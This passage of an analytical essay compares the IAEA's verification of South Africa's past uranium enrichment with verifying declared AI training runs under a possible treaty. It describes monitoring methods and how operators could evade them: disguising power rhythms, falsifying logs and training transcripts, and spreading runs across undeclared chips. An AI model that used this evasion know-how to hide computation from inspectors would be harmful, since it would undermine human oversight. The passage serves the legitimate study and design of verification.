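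Nobody can now reconstruct how much natural and depleted uranium the weapons programme used. A discovery at Somchem makes the AEC's explanation for the missing records more believable. According to Kelley, inspectors learned there that researchers had been testing depleted uranium in anti-tank ammunition. The AEC had cast and machined the metal for them without higher authorities knowing, which embarrassed the officials accompanying the team. The AEC had therefore been just as careless with this metal in a project unrelated to nuclear weapons.

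The missing records also matter little for the HEU total, because the pilot plant needed almost 10 tonnes of natural uranium to make one significant quantity of HEU, far more than a few experimental devices would have contained.

The mines were a larger potential source of unrecorded uranium. South Africa's initial report did not have to include yellowcake, the impure uranium oxide produced from ore, or the plants that made it. Inspectors visited one of these plants near Johannesburg but not a smaller one at Phalaborwa. But anyone who diverted yellowcake would have needed somewhere to enrich it.

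### The workshop at Somchem

A secret centrifuge plant would have been one possibility. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas in fast-turning cylinders called rotors. They use much less electricity than the pilot plant's process did, which makes them easier to hide.

In 1992 the AEC showed inspectors the remains of its centrifuge programme at Pelindaba. The programme had used aluminium, high-strength steel and carbon fibre. The inspectors visited places where the AEC had made the aluminium parts, but the IAEA did not report where the carbon-fibre rotors came from.

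Kelley believes that inspectors missed a chance in 1993 to discover centrifuge work at Somchem. The managers there were not quite ready for the team's visit, so they showed a publicity film. It showed workers winding fibre into tubes for missile bodies, a technique also used to make centrifuge rotors. The inspectors asked to see the workshop. The managers left the room, came back with an official from the Department of Foreign Affairs, and refused. Centrifuges fell outside the agreed scope of the weapons investigation. Kelley learned years later that Somchem had made carbon-fibre rotors for a promising centrifuge programme.

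The refusal is an exception to the generous access that Kelley and others describe. The IAEA reported in 1993 that South Africa had arranged access to every facility the team asked to visit. The team did visit Somchem, but it was not allowed into the workshop there.

The centrifuge program probably made little difference to the HEU total. The AEC planned a group of 48 centrifuges at Pelindaba but never installed it. Even if all 48 had run at 10 SWU a year each, they would have needed more than nine years to make one significant quantity of HEU from natural uranium. A larger secret plant could have changed the total, but no evidence of one has emerged.

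Kelley is more concerned about what happened to the technology. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran and Libya through a network of companies and middlemen. Kelley writes that all the hardware and documents from South Africa's centrifuge programme disappeared and that many South Africans joined Khan's network. He argues that the IAEA might have prevented this if it had been more assertive.

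The evidence for that argument is uneven. Kelley cites only one page of *The Nuclear Express*, a 2009 history by Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, for both the disappearance and the recruitment. He also reports that in 1993 the Circle facility was making magnets of the size and strength used in centrifuges. In his summary he writes only that this work "may have" helped the network, and he does not identify a buyer.

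South African companies did take part in the illicit trade. One firm that had been involved in the weapons programme built equipment to feed uranium gas into Libya's planned enrichment plant. Its role came to light only when Khan's network unravelled in 2003. But a feed system does not contain rotors, so this case does not show that Somchem's technology reached Khan.

Seeing the workshop probably would not have stopped anyone, either. The inspectors had no power to confiscate equipment or to keep unemployed engineers from taking new jobs. They could have made an inventory, though, which might have helped later inspectors notice that something had gone missing. Kelley makes a good case that the IAEA missed important evidence, but a much weaker one that its caution helped Khan.

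### The flash over the South Atlantic

On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, built to detect nuclear tests in the atmosphere, recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic. Atmospheric nuclear explosions typically produce such a flash, and many people suspected South Africa.

Kelley argues that South Africa probably did not have enough HEU for a test by the time of the flash, and reports that the IAEA's analysis of the enrichment records supported this. The dates complicate this argument. According to the IAEA, the pilot plant had made enough HEU for one device by the second half of 1979, and the AEC completed that device in November. But the plant broke down in August and made no more HEU until July 1981, so the HEU in the November device must have left the plant before the flash.

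South Africa may have had enough HEU for one explosion in September, but according to its records, it did not have enough for two devices. If it had exploded one in September, it would have had no HEU for the November device until after the plant resumed production almost two years later.

This reasoning depends on the records for 1978 and 1979, which are harder to check than later ones because the electricity figures start in 1980. At 10,000 SWU a year, the plant could have made about 110 kilograms of HEU enriched to 80 per cent before the breakdown, enough for two devices like the first. South Africa's case therefore depends on evidence that the new plant performed well below its design level. Armscor did not complete a second device until 1982, which fits that evidence. The production records make a South African test unlikely, but they do not rule it out.

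The uranium accounts at Pelindaba are even weaker evidence about a test by another country. Stumpf told inspectors that Israel, the other main suspect, almost certainly used plutonium in its weapons. An Israeli plutonium test would have used none of South Africa's HEU, so it would not have changed the accounts, even if South Africa had lent Israel a port or a ship.

The inspectors raised the subject with South African officials several times in 1993. Kelley recalls that they received almost the same answer each time, which was that South Africa had never used information from any nuclear test in its weapons programme. That wording does not rule out that South Africa conducted a test or helped with someone else's. In private, officials added that South Africa had not conducted a test.

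In 1980 an expert report for the US government concluded that the signal had probably not come from a nuclear explosion. According to Kelley, the official American position is still that the satellite recorded a random event. He notes that President Carter's administration was under strong political pressure to rule out a nuclear explosion. More recent studies of underwater sound and radioactive traces support the view that there was one. Kelley goes further and calls an Israeli test "the international conclusion", which overstates the agreement as long as the United States officially disagrees.

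The evidence that South Africa helped is weaker. Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval officer convicted of spying for the Soviet Union, said in 1994 that the flash came from a joint Israeli and South African test, but he had heard this only through unofficial channels. Kelley also mentions court evidence that South Africa provided a port and other support, but his source is a general history of American nuclear intelligence.

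### What the lost files would have settled

The IAEA's detailed files from 1993 could have helped answer several of these questions, but the agency lost most of them, partly because it had insisted on controlling the findings. A special UN commission and the US government had largely directed the inspections in Iraq, and the IAEA was determined to run the South African investigation alone. When Kelley sent the American ambassador in Vienna a brief note saying that the work was going well, the US mission returned it. This secrecy protected the agency's independence and South Africa's secrets, but it also meant that nobody else had a copy when the IAEA moved offices, staff retired and the files went missing.

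Anyone checking the result today can read the published reports and, with South Africa's permission, measure the HEU it still holds. Repeating the capacity estimate would require the pilot plant's operating logs, but the IAEA received copies of only some of them. If South Africa has preserved the originals, they would be the most valuable source for a new investigation.

Kelley wrote his 2020 account partly to replace what the IAEA had lost. It contains much that is not available elsewhere, but it also shows the risk of depending on one person's reconstruction. His timeline has South Africa stopping HEU production in February 1989, while the AEC told inspectors in 1992 that production had ended in November 1989. In those nine months, at 10,000 SWU a year, the plant could have made HEU containing about 42 kilograms of uranium-235, well over one significant quantity. Kelley probably confused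 the date with the plant's closure in February 1990. Readers can spot the mistake only because the IAEA had published the AEC's date, and no comparable record survives for many other details in his account.

### From the 1993 finding to the broader conclusion

American officials had disagreed about South Africa's declaration from the start. The CIA questioned whether it included all the HEU. In August 1992 the State Department's intelligence analysts objected that some of the evidence suggested honesty, some suggested cheating, and much was consistent with either. The IAEA's 1993 findings made cheating less likely. According to South African History Online, the agency continued its technical assessment into 1994 and confirmed on 19 August that it had verified the dismantling of all six weapons and the unfinished seventh.

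Checking the waste took much longer, more than a decade. Albright writes that the IAEA and South Africa measured small amounts of HEU in thousands of waste drums at Pelindaba. Technicians opened the drums, recorded their contents and scanned them for uranium. The work added a relatively small amount to the declared total, though the revised figure remains secret. The measurements replaced rough estimates of plant losses, which had been one of the best places to hide a small, steady diversion.

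In September 2002, South Africa also adopted the Additional Protocol, an agreement that requires a state to give the IAEA more information about its nuclear activities and access to more places, including uranium mines and ore plants. Until then, inspectors had depended largely on the government's invitation to visit sites without nuclear material. The protocol made some of this access a legal obligation that would also bind later governments.

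In 2004 a special IAEA mission returned to the main weapons sites and to other places capable of similar work, including Somchem. Inspectors interviewed staff and examined equipment again. Kelley reports that they found the old programme dismantled, its equipment distributed to other industries, and no visible nuclear activity at the capable sites. He does not say whether they saw the workshop that Somchem had closed to the team in 1993. The special monitoring ended after this mission.

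The IAEA then reached its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in South Africa remained in peaceful activities. It draws this conclusion for a country only when it has found no sign that anyone has diverted declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities. Kelley and the Belfer Center page on Heinonen's chapter both date the first such conclusion for South Africa to the IAEA's statement for 2010. Some accounts give 2011, probably because the IAEA publishes each statement the following year.

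The broader conclusion describes the present, and the IAEA has to renew it every year. It does not certify the history of the pilot plant. But any HEU hidden in 1991 would still be undeclared today, so each year without any sign of it adds a little support to the original declaration. It adds only a little because a few dozen kilograms of metal in a sealed store could stay unnoticed for decades. Still, by 2010 the IAEA had much better grounds for its statement than in 1992, including the weapons investigation, the waste measurements and its rights under the protocol.

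South Africa also influenced the Additional Protocol, which it later adopted. The PNNL series presents Iraq, South Africa and North Korea as the three cases of the 1990s that led to the protocol. Iraq's secret programme was the main reason for reform. South Africa was more of a trial run, in which inspectors could take environmental samples, follow up foreign intelligence, and examine old operating records with the help of the people who had written them. The government's cooperation made these methods look easier than they would be elsewhere, and North Korea soon refused the access inspectors wanted.

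Specialists still disagree about how much assurance the investigation provided. In June 2021 VERTIC and the University of the Witwatersrand held a workshop on whether the evidence was sufficient. Johann Kellerman, a former South African disarmament official, presented a paper on what should count as sufficient assurance. The treaty sets no percentage or margin of error for deciding this.

### The HEU that remains

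South Africa destroyed its weapons but kept the HEU from them. Albright estimates that it had somewhat more than 800 kilograms of HEU when it joined the NPT, and between 700 and 750 kilograms at the end of 2014. Much of the 2014 stock had been in the SAFARI-1 reactor, as fuel or in uranium targets used to make molybdenum-99 for medical scans. Between 220 and 250 kilograms had never been in a reactor and were enriched to 80 or 90 per cent, enough for about four devices like South Africa's first.

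In a newspaper investigation, *US unease about nuclear weapons fuel takes aim at a South African vault*, Birch and Smith (2015) reported a similar figure, writing that about 485 pounds (220 kilograms) of the weapons uranium remained. They wrote that it gave South Africa a theoretical ability to become a nuclear-weapon state again, but that the United States worried more about theft. The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative news organisation, described repeated friction between the two governments over security at Pelindaba. On two visits a few days apart, a guard waved its reporter through a vehicle entrance.

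The United States has tried to persuade South Africa to give up most of the stock. South Africa needs less of it than before, because SAFARI-1 has run entirely on LEU fuel since 2009. An American official expected 770 used HEU fuel elements to arrive in the United States in 2012 and 2013, but by late 2014 South Africa had not sent them.

South Africa has returned some of the fuel it received from the United States. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019) reports a shipment of 6.3 kilograms in August 2011. Sources disagree about how much HEU the United States had supplied. The James Martin Center gives about 33 kilograms, and Albright gives about 105. The difference does not affect the weapons accounts, because the American fuel was under IAEA safeguards from the beginning.

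Outsiders find it harder each year to compare the remaining HEU with the 1991 inventory. Reactor fuel loses uranium-235 as it burns, and South Africa may have diluted some of its richer uranium to make medical targets. Albright could estimate only that those targets had used 185 to 315 kilograms of HEU enriched to 45 per cent. IAEA inspectors have the operators' detailed accounts and can follow the material much more closely.

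The government has released little since then beyond confirming in August 2024 that the country still held HEU. Nuclear specialist Noël Stott, cited in a report on the South African news site Polity, said that most of it was left over from the weapons programme. The enrichment level is classified, so Albright's figures for 2014 remain the most detailed public estimate.

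## Applying the method to claims about past AI training

Suppose several governments agree to limit the training of powerful AI models, and each has to list the large models its companies and agencies trained before the agreement began. Inspectors would face much the same problem as the IAEA did in 1991. They could examine every model on a government's list and still not know whether the list was complete.

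Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, by running large amounts of data through specialised chips. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It resembles separative work at an enrichment plant because a known set of machines can do only a limited amount of it in a given time.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations. To check correctness, inspectors establish that a developer produced its declared models in the way it claims. To check completeness, they have to rule out both undeclared work in known data centres and the existence of undeclared data centres.

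### What developers have to declare now

No international treaty yet requires such a list. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) discusses AI treaties as a future possibility, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) discusses what such agreements will require.

Some domestic rules do depend on training compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites the European Union's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order, which President Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers must document how much compute and time training took. If a developer is based outside the EU, its representative there must keep this documentation for ten years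 after the model goes on the market.

Ten years is twice as long as safeguards agreements require states to keep nuclear records. But the documentation only summarises a training run, and need not include the detailed logs that an inspector would use to check the summary. The duty also covers only models put on the EU market, so a government that trained a model for its own secret use would not have to keep this documentation.

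### Matching the evidence

Most of the evidence that the IAEA used in South Africa has some counterpart in AI training.

| Evidence in South Africa | Counterpart in AI training | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the pilot plant | Number of chips, their speed and their running time | Some chips may be missing from the count |
| Electricity figures and operating logs | Power readings and job-scheduling logs | Operators can alter or delete them |
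| Enriched uranium | Declared training runs | A developer can overstate what a run used |
| Tails and losses | Idle time, failed runs and other work | Idle time leaves no material behind |
| Scrap, waste and deposits | Saved versions of a model | They exist only if somebody kept them |
| Interviews with plant staff | Interviews with engineers and data centre staff | Staff may lie or know only part of the work |

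The comparison with AI training is weakest for the uranium tails, because South Africa could have measured them again at any time, while the only evidence that a chip sat idle for an hour is in the logs.

Saved versions of a model, called checkpoints, are more promising. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) note in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that developers already save checkpoints routinely during large runs. Developers also have practical reasons to keep their training data, such as finding faults later. Some evidence may therefore survive because the people doing the work needed it, as the pilot plant's logs did.

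Interviews would also work well for checking claims about past AI training. According to Baker and colleagues, large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, about as many as worked at the pilot plant. A hidden training run in a known data centre would involve engineers, managers and operators, and a secret data centre would also involve builders and suppliers. Inspectors could ask each of them about details that should match the declaration. But Baker and colleagues concede that a determined government might tell people only what they needed to know, as South Africa did.

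### Accounting for 20,000 chips

Inspectors could estimate the capacity of a data centre from four numbers:

operations = chips × operations per second × seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that goes into the arithmetic of training. Take 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. If they run for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40 per cent utilisation, the result is:

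20,000 × 10^15 × 8,640,000 × 0.40 = 6.9 × 10^25 operations

The scale is realistic. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that training Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in 2024, used 16,000 H100s.

If the true utilisation was 45 per cent, the chips would have performed another 8.6 × 10^24 operations, just under the AI Act's 10^25 threshold. That would have been enough to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, about 27 times.

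The error is 12.5 per cent of the declared total, which is less than one threshold-sized run. One standard deviation in South Africa's tails came to more than ten significant quantities, so by that measure inspectors could account for this data centre better than the IAEA could balance the pilot plant's uranium. The advantage disappears as the number of chips grows. With 100,000 such chips running for a year, an error of five percentage points amounts to 1.6 × 10^26 operations, or sixteen runs at the threshold.

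Five points may also be optimistic. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can range from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, depending on the work, the chips and the software. For training, about 50 per cent is common. They describe three ways to deal with this uncertainty.

The first is to assume that the developer used its chips efficiently, and to calculate how many hours of chip time the declared runs should have taken:

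chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

In the example, the chips ran for a total of 48 million chip-hours. If the inspectors assume 50 per cent utilisation, the declared run accounts for only 38.4 million of these. The remaining 9.6 million could have performed 1.7 × 10^25 operations, which is well above the threshold. An honest developer with mediocre software would therefore appear to be hiding a run. If the inspectors assume 40 per cent instead, a more efficient developer could hide a run of that size. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on the utilisation that similar data centres have achieved, and helping inefficient developers to reach that level.

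The second way is to estimate the number of operations from the electricity the chips used. But power use also depends on the type of arithmetic, the temperature and the movement of data, and chips often recalculate a result because that is quicker than retrieving it. The third way is to compare the pattern of power use in each period with the pattern the declared work should produce.

For past runs, the obvious source would be the developer's own records of training speed. Inspectors could check these records by rerunning a short part of the declared run on the same type of chip. They could also finalize their capacity estimate before seeing the declared total, as Hooper did in South Africa.

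### What power records can show

Old electricity readings could at least show whether the chips were running. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, training looks like a large and fairly steady industrial load over days or months. Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, draws power less predictably. If a data centre drew steady power for two months when its owner had declared no training, inspectors would have a reason to ask what it was doing.

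More frequent power readings can show what kind of work the chips are doing. During a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange their results, usually about once a second. Power use rises and falls with this cycle. Kimpson and colleagues developed a way to track the cycle even when its speed changes. In simulations, their method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases.

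They also tested eight ways of disguising the rhythm. The most effective hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute periods, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small-scale training, an operator using the disguise needed 93 to 267 per cent more compute to get the same result.

The rate of false alarms matters more over a long period. A hundred days contain 28,800 five-minute periods, so a 1 per cent rate would produce 288 alarms at an innocent data centre. The whole-day calculation avoided much of this problem by allowing only one false alarm per thousand runs. But all the power data came from a computer model, and other work with a similar rhythm can set off the detector.

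The method needs at least two readings a second, so ordinary hourly records would be useless. Inspectors could apply it to a past training run only if somebody had stored readings at that rate during the run, using a meter that the operator could not alter.

Measurements closer to the chip contain more detail. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip ten million times a second. Using 930 five-second recordings, they distinguished training from inference and from other computing with 97 per cent accuracy, including for models that were not in their classifier's training data.

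*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses measurements that chips already provide, such as power and memory use. These are more relevant to past claims because some operators may have saved them for maintenance. According to Kimpson and colleagues, the method was 98.2 per cent accurate, but this fell to between 43 and 87 per cent when an operator disguised the most difficult types of work. The operator also controls the chips that produce the readings.

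### Snapshots stored by the chips

The most direct proposal for finding an undeclared run starts with the chips instead of the developer's list. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that each chip occasionally save a copy of the weights held in its memory, at moments its owner cannot predict. The chip would also record a hash of the copy, a short code that would no longer match the copy if anyone changed the weights in it.

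Inspectors would later choose chips at random and read the hashes. For each hash, the developer would have to produce the matching weights and a training transcript, which lists the run's data, settings and checkpoints. If a hash had no credible transcript, that would be evidence of undeclared training.

The number of chips they would have to inspect in a year is roughly:

n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)

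Here p is the chance of detection that the inspectors want, and q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip contains a snapshot from the forbidden part of a run. Performing 10^25 operations in a year would keep about 317 H100s busy at full speed, or 1.6 per cent of a stock of 20,000. If a chip saves one snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95 per cent chance of saving at least one in thirty days. That makes q about 1.5 per cent, so a 90 per cent chance of detection requires about 150 inspections a year.

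The calculation applies to a run that reaches twice the threshold. Snapshots from the first 10^25 operations can't show that the run crossed the threshold, because the developer could have stopped there. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could monitor ten million chips worldwide for runs of this size, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

Shavit's paper describes a design and its unsolved problems but does not test a working system. The design is also little help in verifying past training. Developers had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips by 2023, many without the necessary security features, and a chip that saved no snapshots in 2024 cannot provide them now.

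### Testing a declared run

A training transcript is useful only if inspectors can tell a real one from an invention. Re-running the whole of it would take as much compute as the original. Choi and colleagues found a cheaper test in the way language models learn. Just after training on a passage of text, a model predicts that passage unusually well, and the effect gradually fades. For a passage d and a checkpoint W, they measured:

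memorisation(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. In a genuine transcript, memorisation of a passage should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it. If the developer invented the checkpoint or changed the order of the data, the jump should be missing or in the wrong place.

They tested this on a 124-million-weight GPT-2 that they trained themselves, and on Pythia models with up to a billion weights. The Pythia tests come closest to checking a claim about past training, because another group had trained those models and published the checkpoints and the order of the data. The effect was clearer in larger models, but weaker near the end of training. Checking 1 per cent of the data would add about 1.3 per cent to the compute of the original run.

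The tests exposed transcripts that joined two separate runs and transcripts with artificial checkpoints in the middle. They could also detect when a developer claimed to have trained a model on more data than was really used. This matters when checking total compute, because a developer could exaggerate a declared run to account for compute used to train a hidden model.

Extra data is harder to find, since inspectors cannot test a model's memory of passages they do not know about. They would have to re-run parts of the training and compare the resulting weights with the next checkpoint. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method could miss a modest amount of extra data if the developer added it in only a few places.

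Two other limits affect old runs. To show that no other data could have produced the same model, the developer must have calculated the run's starting values and data order from a hash of the data before training began. The full method also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because the developer does not know the data in advance.

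### Newer records of training

Researchers have since looked for stronger evidence that requires less computation. One obstacle is that two runs with the same data and settings rarely produce identical weights, because small rounding differences add up. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) concludes that a mismatch between the hashes of two such models therefore proves nothing. *OVIG* (2026) allows for these differences when it compares gradients, the adjustments that training makes to the weights. It also notes that mathematical proofs of every step still require too much computation for routine use with large models.

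*SciCheck* (2026) reduces how much a developer has to store. The system divides a run into short segments and publishes a hash of their checkpoints at regular intervals. It randomly chooses some segments to check only after publishing the hash. The developer keeps those segments and deletes the rest.

If a developer has falsified a fraction r of the segments, and a falsified segment always fails when inspectors re-run it, then checking k segments exposes the fraud with a probability of:

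1 − (1 − r)^k

To have a 90 per cent chance of catching a developer who falsified 5 per cent of a training run, inspectors would need to check 45 segments, or about 230 if the developer falsified only 1 per cent. Once the other checkpoints are gone, however, nobody can choose a new sample. Developers could avoid this by keeping more checkpoints than SciCheck requires, but this would take more storage.

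*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a separate program on the developer's computers that signs a record of each training step and re-runs occasional steps as a check. An outsider can then ask whether a particular piece of data was in the training set. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, training took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory.

The system was designed mainly for checking research papers. Its practical version assumes that the developer cannot tamper with the signing program, even though the program runs on the developer's own machines. Relying on this assumption is a reasonable risk for a research leaderboard but a serious one for a treaty, because a government could assign its best hackers to tampering with the program.

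These records cover only the runs that somebody chose to record, so a developer could document nine models perfectly and omit a tenth. To find the tenth, inspectors still have to compare the declared work with everything the chips did. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposed processor that would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof case and count its operations. With a full count, a developer could show that its chips had no time left for another large run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes recording the data entering and leaving a known group of chips, but leaves the search for undeclared chips to other methods.

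### Why a model is harder to trace than uranium

Unlike the HEU in the vault at Pelindaba, a model can be in more than one place at once. Shavit points out that others can copy a trained model's weights without detection. Inspectors confirmed the return of the weapons HEU, but they could never confirm in the same way that a government had destroyed every copy of a model. A claim about which models a government has trained is easier to check, because copying the weights afterwards does not change how much compute the training took.

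Training also leaves few lasting traces. Enrichment scatters uranium particles that inspectors can collect years later, and Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no obvious equivalent for AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues more broadly that nuclear verification depends on physical measurements that AI lacks. This is a good objection to verifying whether a model is dangerous, but it is less convincing for compute, since inspectors can count chips and measure electricity. However, they have to do much of this while the chips are running, and AI has no counterpart to the old tails and equipment that make nuclear archaeology possible.

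The logs are also easier to falsify than the pilot plant's handwritten ones. Someone who controls a computer system can delete a file in seconds or change thousands of entries with a short program. Other copies may survive with a cloud company, an electricity supplier or a former employee, so a forger would still risk leaving a contradiction. Without such copies, two sets of logs from the same company offer little more assurance than one.

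Data centres also do many more kinds of work than an enrichment plant does. AI chips can train a model, answer users' questions or simulate the climate. If the owner of the 20,000 chips said they spent ten of the hundred days on other work, inspectors would need evidence for 6.9 × 10^24 operations that do not appear in any training run.

For inference, that evidence would include records of what users had asked. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing these records would add only about 0.01 per cent to the cost of running the model, but they suggest developers might keep them for only a few days to protect privacy. That could be long enough for inspectors who check a data centre continuously, but the records would be deleted long before an inspector who arrived two years later could see them.

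The amount of compute that matters also changes over time. A significant quantity of HEU has the same nuclear properties now as in 1991, whereas better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with fewer operations. If the compute needed for a certain ability fell by three-quarters, the unexplained 8.6 × 10^24 operations in the example could account for four times as many hidden models with that ability. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could indefinitely prevent violations at a fixed level of compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that the size of a training run is unlikely to remain a sufficient measure of danger.

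This trend is less of a problem for old runs. A developer who secretly trained a model in 2023 had only the algorithms of 2023, so the run would have taken more compute than training the same model would today. Inspectors should therefore judge an unexplained gap by what developers could have done with that much compute at the time. A hidden old model could still become more dangerous later, because adding new abilities usually takes much less compute than training from scratch.

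All these estimates depend on knowing where the chips are. A government could spread a training run over several data centres or use chips abroad. Undeclared chips, like a secret centrifuge plant, would leave no trace in the records of the known sites.

### Keeping records and tracking chips

Some of these problems would be smaller if developers began preserving evidence before governments reached an agreement. Shavit suggests that companies could publish hashes of their training transcripts now. A hash reveals nothing useful about the model, but it would let inspectors check years later that a transcript was the one the company had at the time. It would serve the same purpose as the ink dating in South Africa, with more precision. It would not prove that the original transcript was accurate, or that the company had published a hash for every run.

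The hashes would be of little use without the files they were computed from. A single checkpoint of a large model can take up terabytes, so companies have a reason to delete old ones. Scheduling logs, power readings and records of chip purchases need much less space. A record-keeping rule could require developers to keep these smaller records for many years, along with a random selection of checkpoints, and to place copies with an organisation they do not control.

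Governments could also track the chips. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips with the technology that efficient AI training needs. Shavit proposed a register that would begin at the factory and record each change of owner. Random inspections would check whether the chips were at their registered locations. Purchase and export records could help extend the register to chips sold before it began, but only where those sales had been recorded at the time.

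Even good records would leave some gaps unexplained. Baker and colleagues recommend that inspectors first ask for clarification, then investigate the doubtful site or period more closely, and ask for more intrusive access if that fails. The IAEA did much the same when it returned to the pilot plant's records in 1993. In an emergency, inspectors could also demand that a developer switch off its chips. That might interrupt a forbidden training run, but it would come too late for a model already trained.

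Baker argues that governments should start with an incomplete system and make it easy to extend. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors. The agency extended them to all declared nuclear facilities in the 1960s and began searching for undeclared ones in the 1990s. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI treaties would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors have managed.

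That conclusion applies to future training on chips with built-in verification, and it assumes engineers can make inspections secure without exposing company secrets. An agreement that began in 2030 could draw on three years of evidence if developers started keeping full records in 2027. For earlier training, inspectors would depend on whatever files companies had kept and what their staff remembered.
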